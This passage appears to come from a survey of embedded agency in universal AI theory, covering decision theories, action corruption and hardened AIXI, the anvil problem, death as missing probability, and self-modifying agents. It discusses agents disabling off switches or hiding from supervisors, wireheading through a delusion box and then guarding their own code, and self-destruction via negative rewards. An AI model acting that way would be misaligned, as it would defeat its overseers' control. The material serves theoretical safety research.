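Everitt and colleagues argue that their time consistency requirement would usually stop a policy-evidential agent from trying to make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains. If it did rain, the strange action would usually not be the best one, so the agent wouldn't carry it out.

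Causal decision theory has no separate policy version. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting all future actions from outside gives the same probability for the next percept as setting only the current one. This is because an action set from outside gives no evidence about the hidden state.

However, the causal rule needs information that a history distribution doesn't contain. Suppose one model treats the parasite as a hidden state, while another treats illness as a random event that happens more often after petting. The two models can give every history the same probability, but a causal agent pets the kitten only under the first. Each evidential rule gives the same answer under both models. Everitt and colleagues say there is no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

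They judge the rules by how much utility an agent ends up with, and find that no rule gets the most utility in every problem. The evidential agents forgo the pleasure of petting the kitten and gain nothing in return, and the causal agent does badly in Newcomb's problem.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent

How similar an opponent has to be before an evidential player cooperates depends on the payoffs. Suppose the players now get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An evidential player believes that the other will make the same choice with probability m, whichever choice that is. Its expected rewards are

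Cooperate: 3m

Defect: m + 5(1−m) = 5 − 4m

Cooperating is better if 7m is greater than 5, so if m exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

In the earlier example with 1,024 possible programs, the other player was a copy with probability about 1/2 under a simplicity prior. If half of the other programs cooperate, m is 0.75, and the evidential player cooperates because it expects 2.25 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. With independent priors, m is barely above 0.5, so the player defects.

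A causal player still defects whatever m is, on the grounds that the other player's choice doesn't depend on its own. Everitt and colleagues state the general principle that an action under my direct control shouldn't change my beliefs about things it doesn't affect.

On the evidential view, an action is informative if it is more likely under some hidden states than others, whether or not it causes anything. Meulemans and colleagues describe the choice in terms of deterministic universes. Supposing an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else, and the agent chooses the action for which the remaining universes are most rewarding. If the other player is an exact copy in the same situation, both cooperate or both defect in every universe, so the outcome that tempts the causal player, defecting while the other cooperates, is impossible.

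This reply is most convincing for exact copies and weaker when the link is only statistical. In the parasite example, the evidential agent gives up a pleasure without becoming any healthier. Everitt and colleagues also point out that their causal graphs leave out the logical connection between two runs of the same program. That connection is the most important fact about playing against a copy, so the causal case for defecting depends partly on a model that omits it.

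### Embedded equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is defined by holding the other players' policies fixed while one player considers changing its own. Meulemans and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with two concepts for players who think their choices may be linked.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions correlate with other players' actions. An embedded equilibrium requires the policies to be best responses given the real similarities between the players. It also requires the players to agree on how to work out what would happen if one of them acted differently. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium, but it can be an embedded equilibrium between copies of the same agent.

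Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents converge to an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which their predictions may differ slightly from the truth. The theorem applies to repeated games in which the players know the rewards and see each other's actions. Each player must use an embedded best response, and its mixture must have both a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth about the universe that the players jointly produce. The players best-respond to their beliefs from the start, and their predictions of actual play become accurate by the merging theorem. If the players don't know the rewards or can't see everything, they converge to a weaker, correlated version of the equilibrium. Reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions.

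The word "subjective" matters because players may never test the beliefs that keep them cooperating. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. If both always cooperate, each can keep believing that if it defected, the other would too.

Now suppose each player sometimes defects at random, using its own source of randomness. When one defects by chance, the other usually still cooperates. With a grain of truth, both players learn that their simultaneous choices are independent given the history, so defecting looks better. This agrees with Kim and Lee's proof that a group of AIQI agents converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each agent meets the conditions of their optimality theorem. Exploration can therefore teach an agent to defect against its own copy, although it also teaches the agent to trust itself in the water.

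## When something else alters the agent's actions

Part 3 of the dualistic assumption is that the world carries out the action the policy selects. A cramp that makes a swimmer sink, whatever the swimmer decides, violates this assumption. So does a worn motor, a stray particle in a processor, or a supervisor who takes over the controls. In all these cases, the policy the agent computes differs from the one shown in the history.

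### Selected and executed actions

Let a be the action that the policy selects and b the action that the world carries out. A corruption function f gives the probability f(b|h,a) that b happens if the agent selects a after history h. The probability that b appears in the history is then

π_f(b|h) = Σₐ π(a|h) f(b|h,a)

If a robot always selects the right action and radiation alters half of its choices, its history looks like that of a robot that tosses coins. An observer can't tell from the history alone that anything interfered, because the resulting policy π_f is itself an ordinary history-based policy, and many combinations of the agent's policy π and the interference f produce the same π_f.

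*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this situation in Markov decision processes. It calls π the virtual policy and π_f the empirical policy. It also lets the corruption depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects a neural network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. If the agent treated such a supervisor as part of its environment, that environment would be policy-dependent, so part 2 would fail as well.

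### The irradiated room

Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits and make the robot misbehave. Suppose that in one room the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong action gives −1, while staying out gives 0.2. Radiation in the room makes the robot's action right only half the time, whatever it selects, so the average reward for entering is 0.

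AIXI keeps entering if its history records executed actions. From its visits, it correctly learns that the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. It then plans as if it will take the best action once inside, so it values entering at 1. Its past mistakes don't change this, because AIXI never treats actions as evidence, even about what it will do later. Over 100 visits, it expects a total reward of 100 but receives about 0, while staying out would have given it 20.

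An agent that predicts its later actions, using the one-step rule from the previous section, can learn to stay out of the room. If it expects to act correctly with probability s, it values entering at 2s − 1, so it enters only if s is above 0.6. Suppose it starts with weight 0.9 on the hypothesis that it acts correctly 99% of the time in the room, and 0.1 on the hypothesis that it does so half the time. It initially values entering at about 0.88, but a single mistake on its first visit lowers this to about 0.15, so it stops going in. Stopping can be the wrong choice, because an agent that really was 99% reliable might make a mistake on its first visit, and if it then always stayed out, it would never correct its estimate.

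Common learning algorithms differ in the same way. Langlois and Everitt show that Q-learning converges to a policy that would be optimal if nothing modified the agent's actions. It updates the value of entering towards the value of the best action inside, which is 1. Sarsa, a related algorithm, updates towards the value of the next action. If that is the action actually carried out, Sarsa assigns entering a value of 0. If it is a fresh sample from the agent's own policy, Sarsa fails to account for the radiation, just as Q-learning does. Methods that compare the total rewards of whole policies, such as evolution strategies, do account for it.

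Ignoring interference can be an advantage when it comes from a human supervisor. A robot that avoids irradiated rooms because its actions go wrong there has the same reason to avoid rooms where a supervisor overrides it. Langlois and Everitt point out that agents trained with Q-learning's objective have no incentive to hide from a supervisor or disable an off switch to avoid being overridden. The drawback is that these agents don't detect and avoid damage to themselves either, because radiation and a supervisor's override are mathematically the same kind of change to their actions.

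### Hardened AIXI

One remedy is to treat the selected action as the agent's action and the executed one as something the agent observes. A robot might see its own arm through a camera, for example. The percept then consists of b together with the usual e, and the agent faces the environment

ν_f(b,e|h,a) = f(b|h,a) ν(e|h,b)

where f and ν depend on the executed actions in h. In this environment, pressing one button sometimes works another. The world now carries out every selection in the trivial sense that selecting is all the agent does, so part 3 holds again.

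For this to work, the agent has to know what it selected in the past, but its records may show only what it did. Hutter and Wyeth therefore devised a version of AIXI that recalculates its earlier selections at every step. Wyeth later named it "hardened AIXI", after the radiation hardening of electronics. The agent starts from the empty history and calculates its first selection, a∗₁. It then adds the first percept it received, e₁, and calculates a∗₂ = π(a∗₁e₁), and so on up to the present. A fixed tie-breaking rule makes these selections unique. Finally, it selects the action AIXI would take after the reconstructed history a∗₁e₁a∗₂e₂…, which may differ from the recorded one.

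Hardened AIXI differs from the usual version only in its off-policy behaviour. AIXI is defined to maximise value from the start, which determines what it does after histories it can produce, but not after a history containing an action it would never have selected. The usual extension to such histories accepts the recorded actions and plans from there, while hardened AIXI replaces them with its own.

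Hardened AIXI under corruption f gets the same value as AIXI would get in ν_f with nothing interfering. The recalculated selections depend only on the percepts. At each step, both agents select the same a∗ after the same percepts, and the next percept has probability f(b|h,a∗)ν(e|h,b) in both cases. Multiplying over all steps gives every sequence of percepts the same probability for both agents. Since the percepts contain the rewards, the values are also the same.

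If f and ν are computable, then ν_f is among the environments that AIXI considers, so hardened AIXI can learn about radiation the way AIXI learns any other rule of a game. In the irradiated room, it learns that selecting the right action gives a reward of 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it values entering at 0 and stays out. The equality does not make hardened AIXI optimal in every such environment, because it still has AIXI's other weaknesses, including its dependence on the prior.

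The argument also assumes that the agent's percepts are recorded correctly and that the recalculation never goes wrong. Radiation strong enough to change a robot's choice could also change its memory of what it saw, or its later reconstruction of what it had meant to do. A practical approximation that has more computing time now than it had earlier may also recalculate a better selection than the one it originally made, and mistake its own earlier error for outside interference. Whether this would lead it to seek more computing power is an open question.

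Hardened AIXI resembles the reality check from *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, but an agent with the reality check repeats its first action forever after any mismatch. This is harmless if mismatches occur only in simulations, but in an irradiated room, a single flipped bit would permanently disable the robot.

### When two actions are always swapped

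Hardened AIXI and the one-step chooser both avoid the irradiated room, but they differ if the corruption follows a usable rule. Suppose a miswired room always swaps the right and wrong actions, with the same payoffs as before. The table shows each agent's average reward per visit once it has learned how its actions turn out there.

| Agent | Irradiated room | Miswired room |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, recording executed actions | Enters, earns 0 | Enters, earns −1 |
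| One-step chooser | Stays out, earns 0.2 | Stays out, earns 0.2 |
| Hardened AIXI | Stays out, earns 0.2 | Enters, earns 1 |

Hardened AIXI learns to select the wrong action, which the room turns into the right one. The one-step chooser correctly predicts that it will take the wrong action in the room, but it can't exploit the swap. Its history contains only executed actions, so it can't represent that selecting one action produces another. In the room, it would always select the right action and execute the wrong one.

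Wyeth considers this "a fairly reasonable answer". In his view, a decision theory should identify the action we would want if we had control, and the one-step chooser specifies the result it wants after any corruption. This is reasonable as a description of preferences, but it is little help to a robot whose crossed wires alter its actions.

He also describes two kinds of situation in which the one-step chooser needs no such repair. In the first, the agent is out of control, meaning that the executed action doesn't depend on the selected one, so any selection is as good as any other. In the second, the agent's actions are noisy, with a small and evenly spread chance of being switched to another action. Selecting the best action still makes that action the most likely one. With two actions, this holds as long as the chance of a switch is below 1/2, but in the miswired room that chance is 1.

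Corruption can even help such an agent learn, because it can take the place of deliberate exploration. Wyeth notes that the agent's estimated action values approach the true ones if programs with access to one reflective oracle can compute the environment, the policy and the corruption, and if the corruption gives every action at least some fixed probability.

The swimmer in the previous section had to choose between planning, which ignores cramps, and predicting, which may leave it without confidence in its own swimming. Hardened AIXI avoids this choice if its assumptions hold. It plans its selections, so it trusts itself to select swimming, but it treats the cramp as part of the environment. This works only if selecting an action can be clearly separated from carrying it out.

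### The anvil problem

The best-known objection to AIXI as a model of an embedded agent is that it cannot anticipate its own destruction. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI and a computable variant of it would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He argues that they cannot conceive of an outside event changing the structure of their own computations. AIXI's planning formula assumes that it will keep choosing the best action, even after an event that would predictably wreck the machine that makes the choices.

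Once embedded in a physical world, AIXI might explain its experience with a hypothesis that combines the laws of physics with a rule for inserting its actions at the motor wires and reading its percepts from the camera wires. Under this hypothesis, if an anvil crushed the processor but spared the wires, AIXI would still receive percepts and control the motors. Watching an anvil destroy an identical robot wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because AIXI's own percepts would continue.

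*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue that presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of its author's own, calls this attitude "immortalism". It treats immortalism as a sign that Solomonoff's method is a poor foundation for AI because the method is Cartesian (dualistic), not because it is incomputable.

Hutter has always denied that AIXI would drop the anvil. For much of history, people believed they had immaterial souls, and most of them still avoided harm despite this dualism. Critics answer that people also feel pain, which teaches them to protect their bodies whatever they believe about their minds, and that people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. A designer could give AIXI something similar by lowering its reward when sensors detect damage, and AIXI could learn from this without knowing what its body was. Another defence is that any agent that learns by trial and error,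 even one with a model of itself, may do something fatal before finding out that it is fatal.

These replies make the anvil less likely to fall, but they don't show that AIXI can represent what the anvil would do to its choices. Wyeth agrees that ordinary AIXI would keep returning to the irradiated room, each time planning to behave properly, but he thinks that hardening lets an agent treat such corruption as part of the outside world. *Anvil Problem* also mentions an argument that redefining AIXI's off-policy behaviour may solve the problem in practice.

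The argument requires engineers to let the agent learn about the world and interfere with its processor in small, reversible ways before giving it powerful motors. Hardened AIXI then observes that its executed actions sometimes differ from its recalculated selections when electrodes touch a certain piece of hardware. The shortest explanation probably uses the laws of physics the agent has already learned, plus a few bits to specify the hardware. Those laws imply that crushing the hardware would permanently corrupt the agent's actions and might leave it with no reward forever, so the agent has a strong reason to leave the anvil alone.

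Hardened AIXI can reach this conclusion without believing that the processor computes its choices. It only needs to understand what goes wrong when someone disturbs the hardware. The argument is informal and applies to a very good approximation of AIXI that has had the right experiences. Without the engineers' experiments, an agent might never connect its choices with a box of electronics, and if it first tested the connection with an anvil, it could destroy the hardware.

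### Death as missing probability

AIXI does have one way to represent its own end. Its class includes environments whose probabilities for the next percept sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying:

L(h,a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e|h,a)

An agent that receives no percept has no new history to act on, so it never acts again. This is provably equivalent to adding a "dead" percept that occurs with probability L(h,a) after history h and action a, gives a reward of 0, and then repeats forever. Every policy has the same value under both descriptions because the extra rewards are all zero. AIXI therefore behaves as though death had a value of 0, although no one assigned death that value.

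This makes the choice of reward scale important, even though adding a constant to every reward normally has no effect on an agent's choices. If we added 1 to each payoff in the irradiated room example, entering would be worth 1 and staying out 1.2, so the robot would still stay out. But suppose an agent can earn 0.3 at every step or take an action that certainly kills it. Death is worth 0, so the agent chooses to live. If its designer subtracts 1 from all rewards, living is worth −0.7 while death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, and seeks it if rewards are always negative.

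They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an AI system would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They acknowledge that such a system would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to end itself.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* questions the interpretation of missing probability as a chance of death, finding no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. Missing probability comes from programs that stop producing predictions, so it can also be read as ignorance about what happens next. The paper explores a cautious rule that assumes the worst possible percepts whenever probability is missing.

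In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before it gives its reward. With γ = 0.5, always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst possible outcome is a reward of 1 at every later step, because the environment has no lower reward. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so it becomes the better choice.

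| Rewards (safe, risky) | Safe policy | Risky policy, if missing probability is death | Risky policy, if it is ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The second row subtracts 1 from each reward. An agent that treats missing probability as death then switches from the safe policy to the risky one, while an agent that treats it as ignorance prefers the risky policy in both rows. The two agree in the second row because the lowest possible reward is now 0, so death and the worst continuation have the same value. Treating missing probability as ignorance therefore removes the odd dependence on the reward scale, but that alone does not justify assuming the worst, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* concedes.

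### Why survivors come to feel safe

Even if missing probability means death, AIXI can't learn from experience how dangerous its environment is. Suppose it gives equal weight to an environment that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step and to a safe one that is otherwise identical. Every step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9. After 20 steps, that environment's weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.11, although the true probability of death at the next step may still be 0.1.

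Martin and colleagues prove that, if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimated chance of dying tends to zero along any infinite history it survives, whatever the true chance is. Only the agent's death could raise the odds of the dangerous environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

An agent that survives would be right to think that its environment is probably safe. If 1,000 agents started in each environment, all 1,000 in the safe one would survive 20 steps, along with about 122 in the dangerous one. But the agent's designers may know that the environment is dangerous, and they can't rely on near misses to make the agent careful. Corrupted actions are more useful as warnings, because an agent can survive them and observe what happened.

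AIXI's growing sense of safety covers only the actions it takes. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI avoids the cliff, so its history is equally likely whether or not the fall would be deadly. Its belief that the cliff is deadly therefore never weakens. AIXI would have to take risks and survive them to become convinced that it couldn't die.

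## Agents computed by their environment

A supervisor or a stray particle can change what an agent does without changing its program. If the program is part of the world, the world can also change or erase it, and every calculation uses time, memory and energy. Such an agent violates part 5 of the dualistic assumption, that the agent's computation runs outside the environment. Part 1, the assumption of fixed channels, also fails, because a magnet near the memory affects the agent without being a percept, and heat from the processor affects the world without being an action.

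### Programs that the world can rewrite

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies variants of AIXI that can use a "delusion box" to change their own inputs. It then also lets the environment read and write the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal.

Ring and Orseau (2011) compared agents that sought reward, a fixed goal, accurate predictions or new knowledge, each with access to a box that let it choose its own inputs. The box undermined all but the knowledge seeker, which has little use for it because inputs it has chosen itself teach it nothing new. A reward seeker can use the box to set its own reward to the maximum. After that, the main thing it can lose is the program that keeps the reward there. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable circumstances, a mortal reward seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code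 intact.

An agent may also rewrite itself deliberately. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that this is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Suppose an agent's utility is the share of a field planted with trees, and it expects to reach 0.6. It could switch to a utility function that always equals 1. Switching is worth 1 under the new function but 0 under the current one, because the altered agent would have no reason to plant anything.

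*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) shows that when the environment can also modify the agent's memory, sometimes only truly random behaviour is optimal. The absent-minded driver illustrates why. He forgets which exit he has reached, so he does best by randomising. A history-based policy can't avoid the need to randomise if the environment can erase the record of the history.

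### From self-modification to space-time embedding

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, published the same year, removes the separation between agent and environment in three stages. It begins with a self-modifying agent that has limited resources. At step t, the agent's program πₜ receives the latest observation and outputs an action and the program πₜ₊₁ that will run next. The program must finish within a fixed number of computation steps, and its code and working memory must fit into a fixed number of bits. If it fails, the machine uses a default output.

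This agent receives only one observation at a time, so it must write anything it needs to remember into its next program. The program therefore also serves as the agent state, and learning is a form of self-modification.

In the second stage, the agent only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program runs. It might install the proposal unchanged, add code for a new sensor, or delete everything. Separate actions and percepts become unnecessary, because the environment can read messages from the proposed program and write replies into the next one. No agent can do well in every environment of this kind, because for any program, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other program a reward of 1.

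A separate computer of unlimited power still runs the programs at this point. In the final stage, the environment runs them, and so determines how much computation the agent gets. Orseau and Ring call the result a space-time-embedded agent. Its value is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ|π₁…πₜ₋₁) ( γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ), summed over every possible πₜ

and the best agent is the π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁). The symbols have the following meanings:

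- π₁ is the initial program, and each later πₜ is whatever the agent's part of the environment contains at step t.
- ρ gives the probability of the next contents, given all the earlier ones. It covers both the running of the program and anything else the world does to it. In practice, it is the designers' best model of the world, or a mixture of models like AIXI's ξ.
- u gives the sequence of contents so far a utility between 0 and 1.
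- γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1, as (1−γ)γ^(t−1) does for a constant discount factor γ.
- V is the expected weighted utility of all the steps still to come.

Without the limit l, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to π₁, because afterwards the environment determines how much space the agent takes up.

### Choosing only the first program

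AIXI's planning formula takes a maximum at every step. Orseau and Ring's formula has a maximum only over π₁, since everything later follows from ρ. Written out in full, the value of an initial program is an ordinary expected value:

V(π₁) = E( γ₂u(π₁π₂) + γ₃u(π₁π₂π₃) + … | π₁ )

No policy has to persist after the first step. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whatever writes the initial program, such as a team of programmers, has a genuine choice, and add that the programmers are part of the environment too. The formula is the extreme case of the history-based description, since it uses a single distribution over histories and doesn't divide them into actions and percepts.

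In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. The environment is a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. One tape initially holds the agent's program, but the machine uses that tape like any other working memory.

Orseau and Ring also describe an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The initial program is a square of cells containing a pattern called the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy it. Suppose that, given what the designers know about the surrounding cells, an unprotected heart has a 0.1 chance of being destroyed at each step, so it lasts ten steps on average. If an initial program with a barrier reduces the chance to 0.02, its heart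 lasts fifty steps on average, so it is the better program, whether or not it contains a description of the utility function.

A program that works out the consequences of its actions changes the world by doing so, so its calculation is partly about itself. Orseau and Ring's definition avoids this difficulty because it ranks programs by their results and leaves open whether the best one reasons about itself. The difficulty remains for anyone who wants to write such a program. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers agents that accept a change to themselves only after finding a proof in its favour. Such an agent may approve obviously bad changes if its rules for trusting proofs are so strong that they become inconsistent, and it can't approve obviously good ones if the rules are too weak. This is partly because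 a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent can't simply verify that a successor with the same axioms is trustworthy.

### Soares's two problems

The formula also requires someone to supply ρ. Soares objects that ρ must already describe our beliefs about the environment, so the formula explains little about how an agent should form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring themselves say they have very little insight into ρ.

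Soares calls the missing part the naturalised induction problem, which is how an agent can learn about the universe that computes it. Solomonoff's theory of prediction specifies a set of environments, a way of scoring predictions and a weight for each environment. All three become unclear for an embedded agent:

- Most computable environments don't contain the agent, so it would be odd to test it on all of them. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a universe to contain a given algorithm.
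- An embedded agent can improve its predictions by building a new sensor or by making its surroundings more predictable. It isn't obvious whether either should raise its score.
- The weights should favour simple universes, but defining simplicity requires knowing what kinds of universe are possible.

Limiting an agent's hypotheses to small programs doesn't help it model a universe that contains it. AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per turn. Suppose such an agent runs a million programs for 1,000 steps each on every turn. The universe computing it must use at least a billion steps per turn, but each of its hypotheses can use only 1,000, so the agent assigns probability zero to its own existence. It may still predict well, just as a weather forecast can be accurate without describing the computer that produced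 it. The omission matters when the agent's own computation affects what happens next.

Soares's other problem is interaction, which is how an agent can achieve goals from inside its universe. To evaluate a choice, we must locate the agent in that universe and then solve the familiar problem of saying what would happen if the agent took an action it never takes.

Rewards based on percepts cause a further difficulty. An agent rewarded for seeing smiling faces can put a photograph in front of its camera. Orseau and Ring's utility function can avoid this problem, because after the first step πₜ can cover the entire environment. But a designer who wants the agent to make diamonds, for example, must still identify diamonds in the states that ρ describes. Soares notes that even "carbon atom" may have no exact counterpart in the true physics.

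### The Heating Up game

In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent can take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute but takes a great deal of computation to reverse. A thermometer in the box measures the agent's temperature, and if the agent gets too hot, the box destroys all the prizes.

Suppose one program immediately takes a single prize, and another tries to reverse the hash, gives up and then takes a single prize. Both have the same policy, but the first earns 1 and the second overheats and earns 0. Even a policy-dependent environment can't represent this difference, because it receives only the policy as input, and the reward depends on how the program computes that policy.

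An agent could learn part of the game from experience. Its designers could include its temperature in its percepts and let it choose a computing budget as one of its actions. If the box destroys the prizes whenever the agent uses more than a million steps in a minute, an ordinary learner can find this limit by trying different budgets over many rounds, without knowing what a processor is. AIXItl can't do this, even with a thermometer, because it runs its huge search on every turn and has no action that would stop the search.

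Other parts require a model of the agent's own computation. Suppose reversing the hash takes 50 million steps. In one-minute trials, the agent never opens the box with a small budget and destroys the prizes with a large one, so a learner would settle for one prize. An agent that knew it could save partial results and that its heat depended on its speed could spread the work over 50 minutes and take all ten prizes. If the agent can play only once, it needs such a model even to find a safe budget, unless it has learned about its hardware elsewhere.

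Critics reply that people can't use willpower to stop their brains from giving off heat either. This is a fair objection to treating the game as a test that any intelligent agent should pass, but an ideal agent might still do better than people can. Wyeth distinguishes between theories of action, policy and agents. The game compares programs that may have identical policies, so it concerns which agent to build, and AIXI's failure doesn't show that its rule for comparing actions is wrong.

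### A robot that can't rewrite itself

Botworld is a simulated grid world in which robots carry their programs in registers that other robots can inspect. In one game, a robot with cargo worth $1 meets a trader with cargo worth $100. The trader will drop its cargo on the third of five steps, but only if the robot's first eight registers show that it has committed itself to dropping its own. To get the $100, the robot has to move next to the trader, rewrite its registers, exchange cargo and return home.

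A short program written for this game succeeds every time. If AIXItl's output goes only to the robot's output register, it never succeeds, however large it is and however many rounds it plays, because it can drop the cargo but can't alter its registers to prove that it will. So any theorem that AIXItl is at least as good as other programs with the same limits on time and length can't apply without qualification to programs running inside Botworld.

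One reply is that AIXItl loses because its outputs can't reach the necessary registers. No program could win under that restriction, and AIXItl could win if someone connected its output to those registers. Defenders of the example answer that after one such output the robot might no longer be running AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. An agent that started without knowing the game would also probably overwrite itself with something useless before it learned the rules.

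Another suggestion is to keep a backup. AIXItl would output a complete temporary program, and the robot would save its current state, run that program and then restore AIXItl. If every temporary program is certain to halt and can't touch the backup, AIXItl can treat writing programs as an ordinary action. This could work in many games, but the trader might require the registers that hold the backup, or something else might damage it. AIXItl also couldn't control the backup or understand that losing it would be fatal.

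The example therefore shows more about AIXItl's channels than about its intelligence. Engineers can add any channel they know matters, but an embedded agent may affect the world in ways nobody has identified.

### Putting assumptions back

Wyeth and Hutter think the version with an agent made only of bits on a tape seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. The heart example supports their doubt, because if no gliders ever arrive and the heart is a stable pattern, the best initial program may be the heart alone, which doesn't learn or decide anything.

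A proposed remedy is to build in some knowledge of the agent's computer. The designers list the state changes that the computer's architecture permits, such as those that follow from its instructions and inputs. Each hypothesis about the world starts with its usual simplicity weight, which is then multiplied by a number p for every change that is not permitted. With p = 0.01, three such changes reduce the weight a millionfold, about as much as adding 20 bits to the hypothesis's description would.

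If p is 0, nothing can interfere with the computer, and the agent is dualistic with limited resources. If p is 1, the designers must write a program without knowing how the computer works. A value in between lets the program rely on its hardware while learning that radiation can flip its bits, or that it can rewrite itself in a way its designers didn't foresee. This is a sensible compromise, but the argument for it is informal and doesn't determine the right value of p.

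Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, instead ask when an embedded agent still has an ordinary policy. Their environments, like the Game of Life, can simulate any algorithm and follow the same local rule everywhere. Let Θ be the cells that hold the agent's internal state, X its input cells, and bᵏ(Θ) the surrounding cells that help determine the state of Θ k steps later. They prove that if

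bᵏ(Θ) = X for some k,

then the agent is equivalent to a policy with an internal state, acting in a partially observed Markov decision process.

This condition is demanding. In the Game of Life, a 10-by-10 block of cells has 44 surrounding cells that can affect it within one step and 96 that can affect it within two, and all of them must count as inputs. A robot modelled with a camera as its only input fails the condition, because heat and radiation also get in. Counting everything that crosses the boundary as a percept restores fixed channels, but it also makes learning harder to distinguish from damage. If a glider hits the block and scrambles its program, the collision counts as a percept and the scrambling as a memory update.

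Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that every agent of this kind has limited capacity, because its internal state occupies a finite part of an unbounded world. They propose an objective called "interactivity", which rewards behaviour for becoming more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. Under this objective, an agent that stops learning is never optimal. This result follows largely from what the objective rewards, so it doesn't show that agents with other goals must keep learning.

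### Where the agent ends

The condition applies to a boundary that someone has already drawn. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on such choices. The account of agency they use requires a system to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt in pursuit of that goal. In their view, whether a system meets each requirement depends on a reference frame the observer has to choose.

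To illustrate the boundary between agent and environment, Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The same question arises for a learning program with a neural network. The agent might include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, with the earlier layers belonging to the environment. Abel and colleagues also cite an earlier result that the optimal policy can change with this choice.

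The other requirements are similarly open to interpretation. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C". Whether it counts as an agent depends on which goals an observer considers meaningful and on what counts as adapting.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. They argue convincingly that many systems have more than one reasonable boundary, but this doesn't make every boundary equally good. Lewandowski and colleagues' condition rules out any boundary that important influences cross anywhere other than at the input cells, although more than one boundary may satisfy it.

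The choice also affects Orseau and Ring's formula. If the heart drifts across the grid, a utility function that checks only the heart's original cells gives 0, while one that follows the pattern gives 1. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the boundary may quickly blur or disappear once the interaction begins. They add that πₜ may then merely represent the part of the world that the utility function evaluates.

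### Reasoning with limited computation

Models with unlimited computation don't address bounded reasoning, because their agents never have to act before finishing a calculation. Demski and Garrabrant note that dualistic theories require the agent to be larger than its environment. Reflective oracles let an agent belong to its own class of hypotheses, but only by answering questions that no ordinary program can. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the main limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent that already computes without limit has no obvious use for a faster processor. Orseau and Ring's best initial program does run on limited resources, but finding it may take unlimited computation, and the definition doesn't explain how the program should use the steps it has. In the Heating Up game, a bounded agent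 must estimate whether it can reverse the hash before it overheats, and decide how much computation to use on the estimate. Soares wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of this kind of uncertainty existed. Logical induction has since filled part of this gap, but its main guarantees concern the long run and don't specify how an agent should use its next million steps.
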